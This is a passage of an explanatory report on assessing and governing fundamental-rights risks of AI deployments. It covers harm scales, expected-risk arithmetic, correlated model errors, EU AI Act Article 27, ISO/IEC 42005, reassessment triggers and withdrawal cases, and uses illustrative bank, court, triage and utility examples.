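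The method rates an interference as low, medium or high on factors such as its duration, its reversibility, how the people affected see it, and what it does to their lives. A person must then judge the case as a whole rather than just add up the ratings.

Gasiola and colleagues favour an ordinal ranking, which orders harms by severity without measuring how far apart they are. They argue that courts already reveal such an order when they decide that one right outweighs another. *AI Harmonics* (2025) adds that the distances between psychological, financial and physical harms may not be meaningfully measurable. Two assessors might agree that one harm is worse than another, but not that it is five times worse.

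The main weakness of a ranking is that it cannot be used for arithmetic. Suppose one case-file assistant causes one severe harm per 1,000 files and another causes four minor ones. If a minor harm counts as 1 and a severe harm as 3, the second assistant is worse, by 4 to 3. If a severe harm counts as 100, the first is far worse. Both scales rank a severe harm above a minor one. Canada's questionnaire avoids this problem only by fixing the points for each answer, which is itself a judgement about how far apart the answers are.

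A ranking taken from court decisions may also be unreliable, because courts weigh rights against each other on the facts of each case. Data protection may outweigh a company's freedom to do business in one case but not in the next. On the rights-based view, any scale, even a ranking, wrongly suggests that some violations are small enough to accept.

The case for ranking is still stronger when an organisation has to decide which uses to examine first, because treating all violations as equal gives it no way to choose. Even with a ranking, comparing one severe harm with many minor ones requires weights.

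Cosentini, Pollicino and colleagues, in *Assessing the Impact of Artificial Intelligence Systems on Fundamental Rights*, use numbers more freely. Staff at the bank Intesa Sanpaolo helped develop their method, which combines a questionnaire with a matrix that scores the impact on specific rights. Scores make projects easier to compare, but a bank that sets the scores for its own lending system has the same opportunity for risk hacking as a provider that chooses the event.

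### Expected risk and severity-first screening

The most common way to combine probability and severity is to multiply them for each event and add up the results:

Expected risk = Σ P(E) × s(E)

P(E) is the probability of event E and s(E) is its severity. Suppose a wasted evening has a severity of 1 and a missed emergency has a severity of 1,000. The triage chatbot misses an emergency in 0.01% of conversations and wastes someone's evening by sending them to hospital needlessly in 2%. A separate booking chatbot wastes someone's evening by sending them to the wrong clinic in 15% of conversations.

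| System | Calculation per conversation | Expected risk |
|---|---|---|
| Triage chatbot | 0.0001 × 1,000 + 0.02 × 1 | 0.12 |
| Booking chatbot | 0.15 × 1 | 0.15 |

By this measure the booking chatbot is riskier, even though the triage chatbot could leave ten people a year with an untreated emergency. Gasiola and colleagues describe this as a gap in expected risk, because a very severe harm can look minor when its probability is low. Assigning a higher severity to missed emergencies would reverse the ranking, but someone would have to justify the number.

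In severity-first screening, the assessor first judges how bad the harm could be and estimates probability only for uses above a severity threshold. If the threshold is permanent injury, the assessor estimates probability for the triage chatbot but not for the booking chatbot. This approach avoids giving a very severe harm an exact number at the start.

The order of assessing severity and probability matters because an assessor who started with probability and dropped every event below 0.1% per conversation would discard missed emergencies before considering their severity. Malgieri and Santos also put severity first, partly because an assessor has to know what the harm is before estimating how likely it is.

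Screening by severity can also overlook small harms that add up. Gasiola and colleagues give the example of social media posts that each slightly affect a user's mental health. The assessor should therefore judge severity by the total effect on a person over time. The threshold should also require a plausible path to the harm, since almost any hospital software could conceivably contribute to a death.

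Gasiola and colleagues argue that the AI Act implicitly puts severity first. It bans some practices because their effects on rights are severe, and its list of high-risk uses covers severe impacts. They add that a listed use can then leave the high-risk class if harm proves unlikely. This last claim is less convincing, because a low probability of harm is not one of the four conditions for exemption.

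One proposal is to combine severity-first screening with a balancing analysis that also considers the benefits of the system's purpose and the costs of regulating it. For example, the EU AI Act bans systems that infer emotions at work but allows them for medical or safety reasons. *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (2025) likewise estimates likelihood and severity before applying a balancing test. Keeping the risk estimate separate from the balancing is sensible, because an organisation that subtracts the benefits too early may never record how many people it expects to harm.

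### Errors that many institutions share

Expected risk can also hide the effect of many institutions using the same model. Suppose 100,000 creditworthy people each apply to five lenders, and every lender wrongly refuses 2% of them. The table compares lenders whose errors are independent with lenders that share one model and make identical errors.

| | Independent errors | One shared model |
|---|---|---|
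| Wrongful refusals | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| People refused at least once | About 9,600 | 2,000 |
| People refused by all five lenders | Almost certainly none | 2,000 |

The expected number of wrongful refusals is the same whether lenders make independent errors or share a model. But for someone buying a home, five refusals are much more than five times as bad as one. With independent errors, nearly everyone who is refused can borrow elsewhere, while with a shared model 2,000 people cannot get a mortgage at all.

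*Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) credits Kleinberg and Raghavan with formalising this problem in 2021. They showed that a shared scoring rule can look like the best choice for each decision-maker and still leave society worse off, because its failures coincide.

Using models from different companies reduces risk less than it would if their errors were independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

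Those models date mostly from 2024 or earlier, but later results are similar. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions.

*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out that how much of this agreement is excessive depends on the baseline, and that some questions are harder than others. Two models with nothing in common might both misread an unusual tax return. The baseline matters for finding the cause of a shared error, but an applicant whom every bank refuses is no better off if the models made the same mistake independently.

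Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants. With 20 firms choosing at random, almost everyone would get an interview somewhere. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% of applicants got no interviews. Some of these exclusions may have been correct because the applicants were unsuitable for the job.

A second simulation, in which each firm could hire only one person, gave a more favourable result. Applicants who found jobs got employers they liked better, on average, when all the firms used the same model, because the favoured applicants had more offers to choose from. This benefit probably would not carry over to mortgages, since a bank that approves one sound applicant can usually approve another too.

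An assessor should treat refusal by every lender as a separate event, with its own probability and severity. A single bank cannot estimate that probability well because it does not know which models its competitors use, but a banking supervisor could ask each bank.

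## Deciding whether to deploy and when to reassess

As well as estimating how many people a system will harm, an organisation deciding whether to use it has to work out how much of that harm its safeguards prevent, whether its current practice does any better, and who is responsible for the harm that remains. It also has to decide in advance what would prompt a reassessment, because an assessment covers only one version of a system and the people who used it at the time.

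### From test results to a decision

Suppose a bank's tests suggest that its mortgage assistant drafts 280 wrongful refusals for every 10,000 applications. Loan officers catch 60% of them, which leaves 112. Half of those 112 applicants ask for a quick second review, which corrects three-quarters of their cases, leaving 70 people wrongly refused.

Officers working without the assistant wrongly refuse 120 applicants, and the same second review reduces that number to 75. The assistant therefore looks slightly better overall, but the result depends on who is applying.

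| Wrongful refusals left per 10,000 applications | Employed (8,500) | Self-employed (1,500) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officers alone | 60 | 15 | 75 |
| Assistant on every file | 40 | 30 | 70 |
| Assistant on employed applicants' files only | 40 | 15 | 55 |

The assistant helps employed applicants but doubles wrongful refusals among self-employed ones. Based on these figures, the bank should deploy it only for employed applicants.

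The arithmetic holds only if the second reviewer's mistakes are unrelated to the loan officer's. If both work from the same misread income figure, the second review will correct far fewer than three-quarters. The bank should therefore test the safeguards together by sending planted errors through both.

The bank also needs evidence of how often officers make mistakes when working without the assistant. If it has just tested the assistant, it may know the assistant's error rate better than its own staff's. It can gather this evidence by having experienced officers recheck a sample of past refusals. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) also recommends that organisations identify alternatives and exit options before deployment. For the bank, an alternative might be ordinary software that flags missing tax returns. An exit option requires enough officers who can still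 decide a file without the assistant.

Some safeguards are only instructions in a prompt, and their effect can be hard to guess. Garcia-Lorite and Merino measure a safeguard's effectiveness by how far it reduces the probability of an unwanted answer:

E = 1 − (probability with the safeguard / probability without it)

They tried this on a harmless question, asking Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite for the best music album ever. At the lowest randomness setting, it chose *The Dark Side of the Moon* in 90% of 50 runs. The share fell to zero when the prompt said the user disliked the album, but only to 74% when the prompt called it overrated, so E was 18%. A bank that adds "be careful with irregular income" to its prompt should measure the effect the same way before counting it as a safeguard.

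### Who accepts the remaining risk

A named person with the authority to stop the project should accept the residual risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) describes four responsibilities that the code requires model providers to allocate: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The code concerns large-scale risks from general-purpose models, but a deployer can divide responsibilities the same way.

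At the bank, the head of mortgage lending could own the risk and sign for it. A risk team would supply the figures and monitor the assistant, internal auditors would check the work, and a board committee would oversee all of them. The software's provider should not sign, because it doesn't decide who gets a loan.

The signed record should include the residual risk, the model version, the limits on use and the date the approval expires. It should also include an explanation of why the risk is acceptable to applicants, because they bear most of it and take no part in the signing.

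### An assurance case for the judge's assistant

For high-risk uses, Otten and colleagues require a structured safety argument, usually called an assurance case. It states a claim about a system in a particular use, gives the argument and evidence for the claim, and records the remaining doubts.

For the court's case-file assistant, the main claim might be that, in disputes over unpaid invoices, judges who use the summary miss no more decisive facts than judges who work without it. The argument is that summaries rarely omit such facts, and that judges notice most omissions because they have read the file. The table gives invented evidence for each part of the argument.

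| Supporting claim | Evidence | Doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries rarely omit a decisive fact | 3 omissions in 300 closed files | The true rate could be about 2.6%, and every file came from one court |
| Judges notice most omissions | Judges noticed 14 of 20 facts that assessors had deleted | The true share could be as low as 46%, and the judges knew it was a test |
| Judges read the file first | The software locks the summary until the judge opens the file | A judge can open a file without reading it |

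Taken at face value, the figures mean that an unnoticed omission affects 0.3% of cases (1% × 30%), or about 1.4% with the pessimistic figures. But the main claim compares these judges with judges who have no assistant, and the table doesn't measure how often judges without one miss a decisive fact. The evidence may show that the assistant is fairly good, but it can't support the claim. The court could test a second group of judges on the same closed files without summaries, or make a weaker claim.

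Finding gaps like this is the main reason to write an assurance case. The main danger is that the team that wants to launch the system also writes the case and collects evidence in its favour. The court could ask someone else to write the best case against the assistant, and require an answer to each doubt before approval. The narrow claim also matters, because evidence about invoices does not justify using the assistant for bail, where an omission could put someone in jail.

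### What Article 27 requires

Article 27 of the EU's AI Act requires some deployers to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use a high-risk system. RGPD's *Fundamental rights impact assessment for high-risk AI systems*, a web copy of the article, lists six elements:

- the process in which the deployer will use the system
- how long and how often the deployer will use it
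- the people and groups it is likely to affect
- the specific risks of harm to them
- how human oversight will work
- what the deployer will do if the harm occurs, including internal governance and complaints

The duty covers public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and anyone who uses a listed system for credit assessment or for pricing life and health insurance. The duty would apply unevenly across the four running cases if they were in the EU.

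| Deployment | Assessment required? |
|---|---|
| Mortgage assistant | Yes, because it assesses creditworthiness |
| Triage chatbot | Yes for a public health service, if the chatbot is on the Annex III list, but not if it is high-risk only as a medical device |
| Case-file assistant | Probably, because a court is a public body |
| Control-room assistant | No, because the article exempts critical infrastructure |

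The exemption for infrastructure is hard to justify to a patient on a home ventilator, who may depend on the utility's operator as much as on any doctor.

Article 27 also sets no limit on the risk a deployer may accept. It requires deployers to describe the risks, but not to estimate their probability, compare them with current practice or give a reason for going ahead. Other parts of the Act impose separate duties, including risk management by the provider. A bank could still complete all six elements without knowing whether its assistant wrongly refuses more people than its staff did.

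Deployers must comply from 2 December 2027. The European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, published on 16 November 2026, opened a consultation on a standard questionnaire. The consultation runs until 15 January 2027. Once the questionnaire is final, deployers will have to complete it and send the results to their market surveillance authority, the regulator that enforces the Act. They must also update the information when they consider that any of the six elements has changed. Deployers have to notice such changes themselves, so a bank that doesn't monitor its loan officers may never learn that its answer on human oversight is out of date.

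### What ISO/IEC 42005 adds

ISO and IEC, the main international standards bodies, published standard 42005, *AI system impact assessment*, in May 2025. It provides guidance for organisations that develop, supply or use AI, and is voluntary unless a contract or another rule requires it.

The standard covers more of the decision than Article 27 does. It has separate clauses on when to assess, who is responsible, how to set thresholds for sensitive and restricted uses, how to approve the result, and how to monitor and review it. The written assessment covers intended and unintended uses, foreseeable misuse, benefits, and harms. One annex contains a sample template, and another explains how to align the work with other assessments.

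A bank could use the standard to organise its approval process and then copy the relevant answers into the EU template. The utility would gain more from the standard, because it has no obligations under Article 27. But the standard lets each organisation set its own thresholds, so following it is not evidence that the risk is low.

### How good rights assessments are in practice

The evidence so far is discouraging, though it comes from before the duty applies. *Assessing high-risk artificial intelligence* (2025), by the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA), found that none of the providers and deployers it interviewed assessed risks to rights in a structured way. They mostly looked at data protection, technical performance, and legal or business risks, and some tested for bias.

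Interviewees also overlooked the rights most relevant to their own work. Nobody in education mentioned the right to education, and nobody in law enforcement mentioned the presumption of innocence or the right to a defence. Interviewees relied heavily on human oversight as a safeguard, but a reviewer's presence is weak evidence that this works unless someone has measured what the reviewer catches. Some people describing the same system disagreed about whether it was high-risk.

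The study was small. Agence Europe's *European Union Agency for Fundamental Rights calls for better assessment of impact* reports 38 interviews in five countries, some of them with experts. FRA conducted them between summer 2024 and early 2025, when many organisations were still waiting for guidance, so practice may have improved since. The study did not cover banks, hospitals or utilities.

Interviews published in October 2026 in *The State of the Practice in Privacy Impact Assessments* suggest that it hasn't improved much. Only a handful of the privacy professionals interviewed had experience of a fundamental rights assessment, and two of them named the method they used. One interviewee worried that assessing rights could mean "invading some other team's scope", and others found such risks hard to measure. When no team is clearly responsible for assessing rights, a bank's privacy office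 may assess how the assistant stores payslips while nobody assesses whether it rejects the right applicants.

The Dutch government tested its own rights assessment in pilot projects before the EU AI Act required one. The Government of the Netherlands' *FRAIA pilot report* (2024) recommended, among other things, better coordination between organisations that use the same algorithm, such as municipalities. Article 27 of the Act allows deployers to reuse an earlier assessment in similar cases, including one by the provider. Reuse saves work on the parts that don't vary, such as the system's known weaknesses, but it is risky for the rest, because two courts with the same software may have very different caseloads and check its output in very different ways.

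Critics doubt that the law will produce careful assessments. *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the AI Act* (2025), from the Spanish consumer federation CECU, objects to the article's limited scope and minimal procedural safeguards. *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)* (2025), by ECNL and the Danish Institute for Human Rights, warns against reducing the assessment to a checklist. A standard template makes answers easier to compare but also easier to copy. A regulator could discourage copying by asking for the test result behind each answer.

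### Changes that call for a new assessment

Five kinds of change can raise the risk of an approved system. The organisation needs a measurable trigger for each, because people can easily argue that a change is not "significant". The figures below are examples for the mortgage assistant.

| Change | Trigger | First response |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | Any change to the model, prompt or document search | Rerun the tests before staff use it |
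| New tools or authority | Any new connection, or any new action the system can take without approval | Classify and assess the use again |
| New group of users or applicants | A group missing from the tests makes up more than 2% of a month's files | Send that group's files to officers, then test |
| Reviewers stop checking | Officers catch fewer than half of planted errors | Reduce the workload and measure again |
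| Use beyond the stated purpose | More than 1% of sampled requests fall outside it | Block such requests, or assess the new use |

A trigger for reassessment should follow from the reasons for approval. The bank approved the assistant for employed applicants because it led to fewer wrongful refusals than officers working alone. Before the second review, officers alone wrongly refuse 96 of these applicants, while the assistant drafts 160 wrongful refusals. If officers catch fewer than 40% of those drafts, the assistant leads to more wrongful refusals than the old process. Setting the trigger at a 50% catch rate gives the bank time to act before the rate falls below 40%.

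The share of drafts that officers change gives an earlier but less certain warning. If it falls by half, the officers may have stopped reading the drafts, or the model may have improved. Planting errors in some drafts can help show which has happened.

New tools should trigger a reassessment even when the model stays the same. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, argue that an agent's legal position depends more on its field, its external actions and whose rights they affect than on how it works internally. In their example, a customer-service agent that finds orders and pays refunds mainly has to meet transparency and data protection rules, but it becomes high-risk if a company integrates it into credit decisions. They advise providers to start with a full inventory of the agent's actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people. Comparing this month's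 inventory with last month's is a simple way to find new connections that nobody reported.

### From summarising to recommending to deciding

Suppose the mortgage assistant at first only summarises applicants' files. If it lists payments without evaluating anyone, it may qualify for one of the EU's exemptions. The bank tests the summaries for missing and misread figures, and approves that use.

Three months later, in 15 of 500 sampled requests, a loan officer asked whether to approve the loan. That is 3%, above the 1% trigger. Nobody has changed the software, but the assistant has begun to recommend decisions, a use the bank never tested. If the assistant's provider had ruled out credit decisions, the bank may also be taking on a provider's duties under Article 25.

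The bank decides that recommendations would be useful. They require most of the work that a summary did not, such as paired tests on applicants' backgrounds, planted errors to test whether officers catch them, and an Article 27 assessment once the duty applies. Based on the results, the bank approves recommendations for employed applicants only.

In the autumn, a manager notices that officers change few drafts and proposes that the assistant send its letters without a signature. This would give the assistant new authority, so the bank recalculates. Without the officers, all 160 wrongful refusals reach employed applicants. The second review reduces them to 100, but that is still more than the 60 when officers work alone, so the proposal would undo the improvement that justified using the assistant.

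In a safer version, the assistant would send approvals and leave refusals to officers. Wrongful refusals would stay at 40, but nobody would check the approvals for loans that applicants can't afford to repay. That harm may take years to appear, and the earlier tests did not measure it, so the bank would need a new test before adopting this version. The bank would also have to show how a person can still oversee the system, as the AI Act requires.

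### Pinned versions and regression tests

Scheduled reviews are too slow to catch a change of model. A provider that released four models every seven weeks, for example, would release about 30 between annual reviews. Most would not matter to the bank, but if one replaced the model inside its assistant, the last test results would immediately be out of date.

A deployer can prevent this by pinning the version, which means keeping its system on the same exact model until it chooses to change. Pinning depends on the contract, because providers retire old models. The bank needs enough notice to test the replacement, and a process that works without the assistant in case the notice is too short. A pinned model also misses improvements, including security fixes, so the bank will still need to change models eventually.

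Before changing versions, the bank runs a regression test, which compares the old and new versions on the same cases to find out what has become worse. Suppose the old version gets 1,920 of 2,000 closed files right and the new one gets 1,940. The new version is more accurate overall, but it may have corrected 50 files and got 30 wrong that the old version got right. If most of those 30 belong to people who earn commission, the bank should keep the old version for them or delay the change. Running the old version twice on the same files shows how many results would have changed anyway.

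Scheduled reviews are still necessary because a model's surroundings change even when the model doesn't. A model fixed at one version can misread a new tax form, and loan officers can grow careless. The Government of Canada suggests more frequent reviews for systems that handle many cases or have a high impact level. It also requires an updated assessment whenever a system's functions or scope change.

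Repeating a fixed set of requests each month can reveal gradual changes. Garcia-Lorite and Merino suggest comparing the answers with those from either the previous period or launch. Suppose the share of "high risk" answers at a bank rises by 2 percentage points a month, and an alarm is set at 5 points. If the bank compares each month with the last, the alarm never sounds, even though the share rises by 24 points in a year. If it compares each month with launch, the alarm sounds in the third month.

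Gradual change is also a legal problem for agents. Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace cannot currently meet the AI Act's requirements. It is unresolved when expected adaptation becomes a substantial modification, which would make the agent a new system in law.

*The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* recommends tracking errors, discriminatory outcomes, workload, security incidents and complaints between reviews. Overworked officers may catch fewer errors, but workload is easy to leave out because it looks like a staffing matter.

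### Incidents and withdrawals

When the assistant contributes to a wrongful refusal, an incident report should record the input, the output, the model version, what the officer saw and did, and what happened to the applicant. The most useful next step is to look for other applicants affected by the same problem. If the model misread one tax return because of a new form, the bank should recheck every refusal that involved the form, since most of those applicants will not know they have reason to complain. Staff should also report errors they caught, because these show which failures the bank relies on them to catch.

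Before launch, the organisation should decide who can turn the system off and what evidence is enough to justify doing so. At a utility, the shift operator may need to turn it off at night without calling a manager. Turning a system off does not correct the decisions already made with it, so a withdrawal plan also has to cover which of them to reopen.

In May 2023, the US National Eating Disorders Association took its chatbot, Tessa, offline after the chatbot gave weight-loss advice, which can be dangerous for people with eating disorders. NPR reported in June that researchers had designed and tested Tessa as a program with prewritten answers, and that the company running it later added a generative AI feature. The association said nobody had told it about the change. The earlier research could not have found the problem because it had tested a different system. A contract requiring notice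 of every change, followed by a new test, would have given the association a chance to find the problem first.

Outside review can catch errors before launch. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026) describes how Missouri's health department published a new algorithm for deciding who qualifies for Medicaid, the US public health insurance for low-income people. Legal aid groups reviewed it, and a formal audit found systemic errors that the department had not corrected before publication. The state delayed the change and had switched to the new algorithm by October 2024. Some people still lost benefits, but fewer than first projected. The algorithm was not a language model, but a health service could publish the rules and test results of a triage chatbot in the same way.

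A favourable assessment does not guarantee that a system will stay in use. Health NZ, New Zealand's public health service, used a scoring tool to rank patients for surgery partly by ethnicity, to correct existing inequities. Politicians and members of the public opposed it in 2023. A review found the tool ethically justifiable, but in August 2024 Health NZ said it would stop using it because clinical need should come first. The review had not settled the disagreement over which factors should count, a question to raise with patients before launch. Health NZ went back to its earlier waiting lists, which had the same inequities. Withdrawing a system therefore calls for comparing it with the old process, as launching one does, because the old process also harms people.
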